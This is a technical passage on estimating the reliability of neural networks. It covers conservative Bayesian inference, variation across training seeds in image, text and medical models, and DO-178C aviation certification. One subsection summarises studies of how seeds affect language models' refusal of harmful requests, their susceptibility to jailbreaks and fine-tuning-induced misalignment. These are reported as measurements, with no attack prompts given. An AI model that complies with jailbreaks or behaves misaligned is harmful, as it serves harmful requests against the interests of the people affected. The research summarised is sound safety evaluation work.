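Ten scores can't confirm that the miss rates follow a beta distribution, and the posterior may depend on how much probability the prior gives to very bad copies. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from 2011, requires only a few beliefs that the evidence supports instead of a complete prior. For example, the assessor might state 90% confidence that a program fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it must act). The method updates every prior that fits these beliefs with the test results and reports the most pessimistic result.

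Suppose the program passes 1,000 tests without failure. The worst prior then puts 90% of its probability on a failure probability of exactly 0.001, because the assessor never claimed that the program was any better than that, and the remaining 10% on about 0.002. If the 10% were on a much higher value, the clean record would nearly rule that value out, and a value just above 0.001 would hardly raise the average. The resulting expected failure probability is 0.00104.

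Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a general version of the problem. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and states a probability for each range. For any number of successes and failures in testing, they derive the lowest probability, over all priors consistent with those stated probabilities, that the software will handle its next m demands correctly. The worst prior again puts all of each range's probability at a single point, and the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the ranges become finer.

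They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst prior for predicting the next m demands differs from the worst prior for an upper limit on the failure probability. A company that has justified a prior as conservative for one safety argument can't assume that the prior is conservative for another.

If the detector misses some images, a very general belief can make the method useless. Suppose the company states only that it is 90% confident that the deployed copy misses at most 1.5% of images. One prior that fits this statement puts the whole 90% on a miss rate of exactly zero. A single miss in testing rules out zero, so all the remaining probability is on miss rates above the limit. To get a useful answer, the company must also state how unlikely very low miss rates are, and it can reasonably base that on the siblings' scores.

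### Replacing a program with one thought to be better

Companies regularly replace a program with one they believe is better, and they want the old program's record to count for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues adapted conservative Bayesian inference to this case. The assessor supplies a belief about the old program A, a confidence c that the new program B is no worse than A, and the number of tests B has run without failure. The tests must resemble real use, and their outcomes must be independent.

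In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% confident that A fails on at most 0.1% of demands, and 90% confident that B is no worse. The chances that these beliefs are wrong are 1% and 10%, so both hold with a probability of at least 89%. If both hold, B also fails on at most 0.1% of demands. Otherwise the assessor has claimed nothing about B, and in the worst case it fails every time. Before any testing, the worst-case expected failure probability is

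1 − 0.89 × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.111

Ten tests without failure bring the figure down to 0.0051, a thousand to 0.00104, and ten thousand to about 0.001. Further tests can't bring it below 0.001, because the assessor never claimed that A was better than that, and in the worst case B is only as good as A. An assessor who wants a lower figure needs evidence that A may be much better than 0.001. With 50% confidence that A has no faults, the figure after ten thousand tests drops to 0.000037. But the maker of the runway detector can't claim that confidence, because a network that misses 1% of its images certainly has faults.

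Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the distribution of A's failure probability as the prior for B is not necessarily cautious, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. In another of their examples, A has an expected failure probability of about 0.001, and B passes 100,000 tests. Using A's distribution as the prior gives B an expected failure probability of about 0.000009, while the worst case is 0.000026, almost three times as high. In the worst case, B is as good as A where A is good and just good enough to pass the tests where A is bad, so passing them rules out less.

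The shortcut is sound for sibling models. A copy trained with a new seed is another draw from the same distribution, which is therefore the right prior for it. If the company retrains on newer data, it knows at most that the new copy should be no worse, so the warning applies.

### Proven in use

A "proven in use" argument justifies a system by its good record elsewhere. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such a record only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) say one could reasonably object that this is too strict. After a small change, the old record is no longer a sample of the new system's behaviour, but it remains relevant because small changes rarely reduce reliability radically. It is hard to say how much less the old record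 should count.

They extend the method for replacements to these cases, including the same system in a new environment. They give examples of why an assessor might believe that the new situation is no worse, and some are stronger than others. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, every unsafe failure of the combination is one the old system would also have had, so the failure probability can't go up, whatever it was before, unless the monitor causes failures. This argument also works for neural networks. Adding a radar check to a frozen detector doesn't change the detector's weights, so its record still describes it.

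Repairing known faults is weaker evidence, since a repair sometimes introduces new faults. The closest equivalent for a network is further training on the images it got wrong. This training changes weights that also affect the network's response to other images, so the company can't assume the network will still get those right.

An assessor may also have confidence in B because its developers used a better method. Salako and colleagues point out that this confidence is about the method's products in general. Even a good method can produce an unusually poor system, and the system B replaces may be an unusually good product of a worse method. This doubt applies to any retrained network, even if the new training process is better on average.

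The exact belief also matters, because Salako and colleagues found that similar-sounding beliefs sometimes support substantially different claims. An assessor who is 90% confident that B is no worse than A may have that confidence whether A is good or bad. But the remaining doubt may instead apply only when A is good, in which case A's good record supports a much weaker claim about B.

Sibling models show why the second reading can't be ignored. Suppose the company has deployed the best of ten models trained from different seeds and replaces it with an eleventh trained from a new seed. All eleven are equally likely to be the best, so the new model has only a 1 in 11 chance of matching or beating the old one. The better the old model was, the more likely its replacement is to be worse.

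### Conditions for retrained networks

Test results for one program carry over to another only if both come from the same process, the results are not a selected subset, the operating conditions match, and there is good reason to believe the new program is no worse than the tested one. Retrained networks satisfy some of these conditions more easily than ordinary software does.

**Same process.** *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini) reports that assessors in the UK nuclear industry cautiously treat an altered program as a new one that can't rely on its predecessor's record. Under this rule, even a new seed would make a new program. A less strict assessor could accept that a new seed leaves the process the same if the data, code and settings are unchanged. Changes beyond the seed are harder to judge because, as *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based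 Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) noted, nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software development processes are. A network's developer can at least train several copies under the old and new processes and compare them, but only on the kinds of input in the tests.

The estimate that the siblings are worth 1,235 images assumes that their scores are a fair sample of what the process produces. If the company trained twelve copies and dropped two that each missed 3% of their images, the mean of all twelve would be 1.33%, with a standard deviation of 0.82 points, and the siblings would be worth only about 200 images. Choosing the deployed copy by its own test score is a smaller problem if every score goes into the calculation, because the weighted average corrects for the luck in the best score. As in case C, the 11% weight on the siblings removes 11% of the deployed copy's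 apparent advantage.

**Same operating conditions.** A program's failure probability depends on which demands it fails and how often each demand occurs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, call these the failure set and the demand profile. A program with a fixed failure set can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Because each sibling has its own failure set, a new demand profile can change both the average and the spread of the siblings' failure probabilities.

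The tests must also be independent, or the assessor must allow for doubt about their independence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allowed for the possibility that one failure makes the next more likely. They found that in some scenarios a long run without any failures gives less confidence than a run with a few failures. One reason is that an unbroken run of successes may mean the tests were too similar, as ten thousand consecutive frames of the same runway might be.

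**No worse than the tested items.** For seeds, the confidence c that an untested copy is no worse than the tested ones follows from exchangeability, so the assessor doesn't have to judge it. A new copy is as likely to be worse than a given sibling as better, so c is 50% for one sibling. For the worst of ten siblings, c is 10/11, or about 91%. If the tests justify 99% confidence that the worst sibling misses at most 1.8% of images, the formula for replacements gives an untested eleventh copy a worst-case expected miss rate of about 12%, even though the siblings average 1%. The figure is high because the worst case assumes that a copy worse than all ten would miss every image. Nobody expects that, but ruling it out takes either a further assumption about the distribution or a test of the copy itself.

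### Failure rates too low to test

A few thousand images will show whether a copy meets a limit of 1.5%. Some safety requirements are far stricter. Aviation authorities allow fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 why no feasible amount of testing can show that a program meets such a limit.

To claim with 99% confidence that a program fails on at most a fraction p of demands, a tester needs n tests without a failure, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01, so n is about 4.6/p. That is 4,600 tests for a p of 1 in 1,000, 46,000 for 1 in 10,000, and 4.6 billion for 1 in a billion. If the program fails a test, the tester has to start again after the repair.

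The 1993 paper used a Bayesian calculation for a program that runs continuously. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it the probability

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of running for a further t hours. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. To have an even chance that the program runs for another billion hours, the observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years.

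A strong prior belief could make up the difference, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that belief. In one of their examples, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the company can test for only a thousand, so the assessor must in effect already believe that the program meets the requirement before testing starts.

A good record with earlier products isn't enough to justify such a belief. If a process has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the assessor had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is

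(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If ten sibling models all met their requirement, the formula would give a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one will too. To reach 99%, the company would need 98 successes and no failures. Littlewood and Strigini think even these figures are probably optimistic, because the next project is unlikely to resemble the earlier ones closely enough. Models that differ only in their seed avoid that problem, but the formula also assumes that the company knows which of its earlier models met the requirement. If the requirement is at most one failure in a billion hours, the company would have to test every sibling for billions of hours to find out.

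Adding up the siblings' test time doesn't help either. Suppose ten copies each pass 46,000 tests without failure. If all 460,000 tests had been run on one program, they would support a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. But if one copy in twenty has a defect that makes it fail once in every 100 demands, and the others never fail, the chance that none of the ten tested copies has the defect is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A clean record would therefore be the likely result, even though the average failure probability of the process would be 1 in 2,000, fifty times higher than the pooled figure. The 460,000 tests cover only ten models, too few to reliably include a defective one. Running 46,000 tests on a defective copy would almost certainly reveal the problem within the first thousand.

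Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggested designing the wider system so that no single program needs such a low failure rate. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry already did not allow assessors to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and required separate safety mechanisms to provide the rest of the protection.

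## Experiments that train the same model many times

The answers to cases A, B and C depend heavily on the runway detector's seed spread of 0.3 points, which is an invented figure. Researchers have measured real spreads by training the same network tens, hundreds or thousands of times. The copies usually score almost the same on test data from the same source as the training data, but they can differ widely on stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way, such as blurred photographs.

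### Scores on ordinary test data

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. Each run took 30 seconds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard noted that computer vision researchers widely regard a gap of that size as a significant improvement, but here only the seed differed. Longer training with 500 seeds raised the average to 90.70% and hardly changed the spread.

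Picard also ran 50 seeds for each of three networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by just under half a point. The 50 runs of each network started from the same pretrained weights, with only the last layer new, so Picard expected training from scratch to produce a larger spread.

Picard inferred that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested that idea by training 60,000 copies of a similar network. Jordan divided the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and scored every copy on both. If some copies were intrinsically better, those that did well on one half should also do well on the other. But the best quarter of the copies on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average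 on the second, and the single best copy scored no better than average there.

Errors on different test images were almost unrelated across the copies. For example, 36.2% of the copies classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the copies would get both right, and 21.83% did. The copies therefore made nearly the same number of mistakes, though not all on the same images.

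Jordan turned this into a way of measuring real differences between copies. Let ε_i be the share of copies that get test image i wrong, which is Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function for that image. If errors on different images are unrelated, the variance of the test error across seeds is

(1/n²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

An image that every copy gets wrong adds nothing to this sum, so the result is smaller than the p(1 − p)/n that applies when each copy has its own test images. For the CIFAR-10 networks, it was smaller by a factor of about 2.5. The predicted standard deviation was 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Jordan proved that subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance and multiplying by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in the copies' true error rates. By this estimate, the standard deviation of L(s) was only 0.033 points.

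At that spread and an average error of 5.6%, the formula for the worth of sibling results gives about 480,000 test images. Testing siblings is therefore as informative as testing the deployed classifier itself on that many images, which few developers could do.

The small spread depends on the training settings. When Jordan cut training from 64 passes through the data to 4, the standard deviation of the true error rates rose to 0.52 points. Doubling the learning rate (the size of each training step) from its best value raised the variance of the true error rates about fivefold, but the spread of the test scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points. A company can therefore try to reduce its seed spread by changing its training settings, but the raw test scores may not show whether it has succeeded.

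Fine-tuning, or training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, gives less uniform results. In 2020 Dodge and colleagues ran 2,100 fine-tuning trials with BERT and found that keeping the best of many runs substantially improved scores on validation data, the held-out examples that developers use to choose between models. Jordan later fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether pairs of sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data, so a copy chosen for its high validation score would mostly have been lucky. For the larger model, the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller one, and choosing the best copy would produce a real improvement. Mosbach and colleagues had proposed remedies for this instability,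 such as increasing the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer.

### Scores on stress tests

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence implies the other. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which measures whether a model uses sentence structure. Some HANS items swap the subject and the object, so the model must recognize that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these items ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the copies.

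*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some copies as using sentence structure and others as relying on which words the two sentences shared. Juneja and colleagues later found that the two groups also occupy separate regions of the space of possible weights. A path of weight settings that all fit the training data well can connect two copies only if they belong to the same group. If this held for other tasks, a developer might identify an untested copy's group from its weights and predict its behavior from stress tests of other copies in that group. The evidence so far comes from one fine-tuning experiment.

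All 100 copies started from one pretrained BERT. D'Amour and colleagues replicated the instability and showed that the pretraining seed also matters. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, every copy's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings, but the copies differed substantially in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

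Their image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet from different seeds, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, fine-tuned from one set of weights pretrained on a far bigger dataset. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with artificial damage at the highest severity, and ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

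| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The difference in accuracy between two randomly chosen copies has a standard deviation √2 times the standard deviation across seeds. For ResNet-50, that is about 0.15 points on ordinary images and 3.4 points on pixelated ones. On pixelated images, the other copies' results estimate one copy's accuracy only about as precisely as testing that copy on 275 images, by the same formula that gave 480,000 for CIFAR-10. Changes in brightness had little effect on the spread across seeds, so we can't assume that every unfamiliar condition makes copies diverge.

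Copies with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual images. On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%.

In case C, the company ships the copy with the best ordinary score, and D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that this may do little to improve performance in unusual conditions. For both ResNet-50 and BiT, the correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on each type of damaged image was weak, and every 95% interval included zero. Agreement was somewhat better on ObjectNet, where the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (interval 0.13 to 0.71).

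Jordan later confirmed the pattern with 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller network, after removing the test noise. The true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.071 points on a set of new images collected to match them. On three sets that differ from the training data, the standard deviation was between 0.18 and 0.26 points. A copy's accuracy on one stress test was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. For example, accuracy on sketches explained about 0.1% of the variance in accuracy on ObjectNet. Only one pair of tests had a notable correlation, with one explaining 14% of the variance in the other, and both of those tests contained many sketches.

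D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in two medical systems. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 ordinary test images. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007 in a test that accounted for the smaller number of images). They also compared the calibration of two copies, meaning how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. Calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

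The evidence from the other system, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Accuracy varied more across ten copies within some skin types than it did overall, but smaller groups of images give noisier scores. A test that shuffled the skin type labels to see how much variation chance would produce gave p-values of 0.29 for type II, 0.54 for type III, 0.03 for type IV and 0.42 for type V. One value of 0.03 among four is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

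Studies since then have measured spreads for other medical tasks, though mostly on ordinary test data. Sanchez and colleagues collected results for models that outline organs and tumours or detect cancers, and the standard deviations across seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. The largest was for a model that detects cancer in lymph nodes, and it fell to 0.5 when the researchers combined the predictions of several copies. The largest test set they report had 188 cases, so some of these spreads may be test noise. Sanchez and colleagues expect variation within patient groups to remain substantial even where more data shrinks the overall variation.

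### Certified robustness across ten seeds

Some safety arguments rely on mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter the network's answer. For an image, a small change shifts each pixel by at most a chosen amount ε. A model's certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeds. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much this share depends on the seed.

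They trained ten copies of ResNet4, a small image classifier with four layers, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained ten more on images of the surface of Mars, which the network had to sort by whether they showed frost. They then ran a leading verifier on the first 100 test images for each copy, with a limit of five minutes per proof. To see whether a good copy stays good on other inputs, they split the 100 inputs into two halves and correlated the number of successful proofs in each. Their results for each value of ε were:

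| Dataset | ε | Mean proofs out of 100 | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 41.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 31.1% |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 45.5% |
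| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 57.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 73.3% |

Accuracy across the MNIST copies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, while certified robustness at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The gap in certified robustness between the best and worst copies reached 83 inputs out of 100. Across the Mars copies, accuracy varied by 0.198 points and certified robustness by up to 11.8 points.

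On MNIST the differences between copies are real. Random choice of 100 inputs can account for a standard deviation of at most about 5 points, and the correlations between halves are close to 100%. By the formula used earlier, the ten siblings' results at ε = 0.007 are only about as informative as two test inputs.

The size of the spread depends partly on where the researchers set ε. As ε rose from 0.006 to 0.008, the average number of proofs fell from about 82 to 22, or roughly 30 for each step of 0.001. A copy that tolerates slightly larger changes than the others will therefore pass many more proofs in this range. A standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the change a copy can tolerate, about a seventh of the ε tested.

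The Mars results are harder to interpret. At five of the six values of ε, the spread was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not much more than the random choice of inputs could produce. At ε = 0.0006, where the correlation between the two halves of the inputs is 0.311, a standard correction for test length suggests that about 47% of the variance in the 100-input results reflects real differences between copies. If so, the best copy would keep about half of its advantage on new inputs. But the correlation is based on only ten copies, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79.

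Le and Cao stopped training each copy once it reached a set accuracy on the test data, 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars frost. This helped make the accuracies similar, so the stopping rule partly explains why accuracy varied so little while robustness varied so much. The copies may also have trained for different lengths of time, in which case they differ in more than their seeds. The verified inputs also come from the same test data used to decide when to stop. The paper reports the lowest correlations inconsistently. Its review of earlier work gives 96.3% for MNIST and 45.5% for Mars frost, while its results table gives 96.6% and 31.1%.

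Le and Cao compared their spreads with the gains that eleven papers on certified robustness had claimed for new methods, none with a confidence interval. The highest MNIST spread was clearly larger than the largest gain, 9.85 points. The highest Mars spread was significantly larger than the second-largest gain, 8.5 points, but not significantly larger than the largest. The spread depends on ε, and at other values of ε the Mars spreads were smaller than several of the gains. Even so, a gain of a few points is weak evidence for a new method without repeated training.

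Their correlations are very different from Jordan's result for accuracy, for which Le and Cao report a correlation of 3.1% between the two halves of the test data. A standard deviation of 0.033 points in the true error rates would produce about that correlation on halves of 5,000 images. A copy's high score on one half was nearly all luck for accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly all a real difference between copies for certified robustness on MNIST, and somewhere in between on the Mars images. Le and Cao conclude that choosing the copy with the best verification result does not reliably yield a better model. This objection matters mainly when the developer can also test the chosen copy.

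### Refusals and misalignment in language models

A few studies have measured how much a language model's refusal of harmful requests depends on the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They gave every copy 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised that share substantially in every case, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the seed.

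The size of the effect varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama-3.2-1B trained with different seeds fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of this gap comes from randomness in how the models pick each word, which depends on the temperature setting. That setting appears to have been 0.7 in the extreme case. If all five copies had the same true rate, chance alone would make the highest and lowest measured rates differ by up to about 4.6 points on average. The observed gap is about twice that, but it's also the largest among many combinations of model, dataset and training length.

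Randomness in generation can make even one frozen model respond differently to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that changing the random seed for generation switched a model's response between refusal and compliance on 19.4% of prompts at temperature 1.0 and on 7.8% at temperature 0. If a study tests each copy only once at a high temperature, the differences it measures between training seeds will include some of this variation.

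Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated these sources in a much larger experiment. Developers usually pretrain a language model at length on general text, then post-train it more briefly to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues used 25 sets of pretraining text, with three pretraining seeds for each. They post-trained each of the 75 resulting models with two further seeds, which produced 150 models with a billion weights each. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), 20 times per prompt. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how closely the two models' non-refusal rates correlated across prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

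Two models from the same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds, had an average correlation of 0.984 in which prompts they failed to refuse. With a different pretraining seed but the same text, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the text as well lowered it only a little further, to 0.779. So the particular pretraining run mattered much more than the text. The drop from changing the pretraining seed appeared for all 25 sets of text, and at two smaller model sizes for the one set tested.

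The seed also changed how often a model failed to refuse. About 49% of the variance in the overall rate came from the pretraining text, 32% from the pretraining run and 19% from the post-training seed, though these shares are very uncertain. A model's rate typically differed from the average for its text by 3.4 points, about as much as the averages for different texts differed from one another. When Chang and colleagues compared two texts using one model trained on each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time.

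The absolute rates are uncertain because the program that judged the responses missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which an audit adjusted to about 28%. To check whether these mistakes also explained the correlations, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than models from different runs.

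These results matter for any experiment that repeats only the last stage of training. Picard's ImageNet runs, McCoy and colleagues' BERTs and Fraser and colleagues' language models all started from fixed pretrained weights. Such an experiment can show a small spread even if a new pretraining run would produce a noticeably different model. For a developer who keeps the pretrained weights and repeats only the post-training, the small spread is the relevant one, and there is more reason to apply evidence about one model to another. Even then, not all of the evidence carries over. Among prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, its closest sibling did the same on only 75%, though noise around that strict cut-off explains part of the difference.

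The same care is needed in studies of emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats most of its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean, which doesn't show how far a single model may lie from it. If a study reported the standard deviation of three results, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would still run from about half the reported figure to more than six times that figure.

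*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models on eight types of misaligned behaviour and finds that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can differ substantially in which types they show. These models differ in more than their seeds, so the comparison doesn't measure variation across seeds. But it suggests that studies of that variation should report the spread for each type of behaviour as well as for the overall rate.

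### Retraining from the same seed

In case B, the company may have lost the stored weights of a tested copy and tried to recover them by training again from the same seed. This should in principle repeat the run exactly, but the processors in a large computer may add numbers in a slightly different order each time. That changes the rounding, and training magnifies these small differences.

Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 before training and left the seed unchanged. After 128 passes through the data, the altered network's predictions differed from the original's on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks trained from different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect.

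Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their billion-weight language models twice more from its original seed, with the same text and starting weights but on different machines. After post-training, models from these reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another and with models from the original run. The average was 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Repeating the seed therefore produced models only slightly more alike than those from different seeds. The change of machines had no detectable effect, since the two reruns, which used the same hardware, differed from each other about as much as from the original.

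Recording the seed is not a substitute for storing the weights unless the developer has shown that its software and hardware reproduce a run exactly. Otherwise, if the weights are lost and the model is retrained from the same seed, the original's test results count only as results for a different model from the same training process.

### Untested conditions and costly runs

As in the fog example, researchers who train a model many times can see differences between the copies only under the conditions they test. They could not have detected the problem with the fifth camera from the retinal models' agreement on the four familiar ones. Measuring the spread also doesn't show which copies are good. A fine-tuned BERT with 84% on MNLI might get none of the swapped sentences right or two thirds of them, and there is no way to tell which from its MNLI score.

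These experiments are also limited by the computing they require. Picard estimated that training the ImageNet networks from scratch would have taken 50 to 100 times the computing budget. The computing needed for language models grows quickly with their size, so Chang and colleagues stopped at a billion weights. They cite Madaan and colleagues, who pretrained ten models of seven billion weights that differed only in their initial weights. Each run took about 15,000 hours of high-end graphics processor time, or 150,000 for all ten.

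Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, as they did for the detector. Le and Cao measured a spread of 11.8 points on the Mars images, but the true spread could be anywhere from 8 to 22 points. With five runs, the 95% interval would extend from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value.

The experiments give no consistent rule for estimating a large model's spread from smaller versions, as a developer might try to do when repeating the large run is too expensive. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, the larger had ten times the spread of the smaller. BiT, which is larger than ResNet-50 and trained on more data, had a third of ResNet-50's spread on pixelated images but more than twice its spread on images with changed contrast. In Chang and colleagues' models, the gap in correlation between models that shared a pretraining run and those that shared only the text was 0.204 at 150 million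 weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion.

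## Whether a variance report is process assurance under DO-178C

The company that makes the runway detector can report how much its results vary across training seeds. An assessor can't judge the report's value for certification until someone decides what kind of evidence it is. DO-178C has separate rules for auditing the developers' work, testing the finished software and qualifying the tools that produce it, and a variance report resembles the evidence for each in some way.

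### What DO-178C requires

The American standards body RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982 and the current edition, DO-178C, in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. Most airliner software gets approved by complying with this standard, although the FAA also accepts other means of compliance.

DO-178C divides software into five levels according to the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). The list of objectives grows from Level D up to Level A, and Level E has none. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, points out that the activities DO-178C describes are only suggestions. A developer has to meet the objectives but may propose other ways of doing so.

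The applicant first writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, to tell the authority how it intends to comply, and further plans for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Engineers then turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, write the code and produce the executable object code, the machine instructions that run on the aircraft. From Level C upward they also write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly.

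Verification checks each step against the one before it. Reviewers check, for example, that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and testers run the executable object code to see whether it meets the high-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs. At Level C, the tests must also exercise every statement in the code. Level B also requires them to exercise every outcome of every decision, and Level A adds tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

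Under configuration management, developers label every item, record problems and changes, archive old versions and control which software goes onto which aircraft. Holloway and Graydon explain that without unambiguous labels, nobody could tell which version of the code a test result applies to. They add that without control over the compilers and other development tools, nobody could recreate a given version exactly, because a different compiler release might produce slightly different code. All the configuration management objectives apply at every level from D to A.

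### The audit of the developers' work

DO-178C calls its check on the developers "software quality assurance". DO-254, the standard for airborne electronic hardware, and ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, call the equivalent check "process assurance". The question under DO-178C is therefore whether a variance report could serve as software quality assurance.

Quality assurance staff need enough independence from the development team to insist on corrections. At Level D, they must obtain assurance that the developers followed the approved plans and that a conformity review took place before the software's release. From Level C upward, they must also check that the plans comply with DO-178C, that the developers followed the approved standards for requirements, design and code, and that each phase of work met its conditions before the next began. Their records are audit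 reports and lists of deviations. No quality assurance objective limits how often the software may fail.

### How process evidence is supposed to support a claim about the product

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes certification as the scrutiny of an argument that evidence justifies certain claims about safety. Tests and mathematical proofs are evidence about the product, while developers' qualifications and adherence to coding standards are evidence about the process of building it. A safety case states the argument explicitly. The committee that wrote a standard such as DO-178C presumably debated the argument, but the text specifies the required evidence and includes very little of the reasoning.

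Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, began to reconstruct that reasoning by sorting the objectives into three groups. An objective belongs to the primary argument if the software can't be correct unless the developer has met it. For example, the executable object code must comply with the high-level requirements. An objective belongs to the confidence argument if meeting it gives more reason to believe the software is correct, such as running every statement in tests. A program can be correct even if its testers never ran some of its statements. The remaining objectives, such as defining the planned activities, only set the context. Holloway's initial count was as follows.

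| Software level | Objectives | Primary argument | Confidence argument | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 21 | 36 | 14 |
| B | 69 | 20 | 35 | 14 |
| C | 63 | 18 | 31 | 14 |
| D | 26 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

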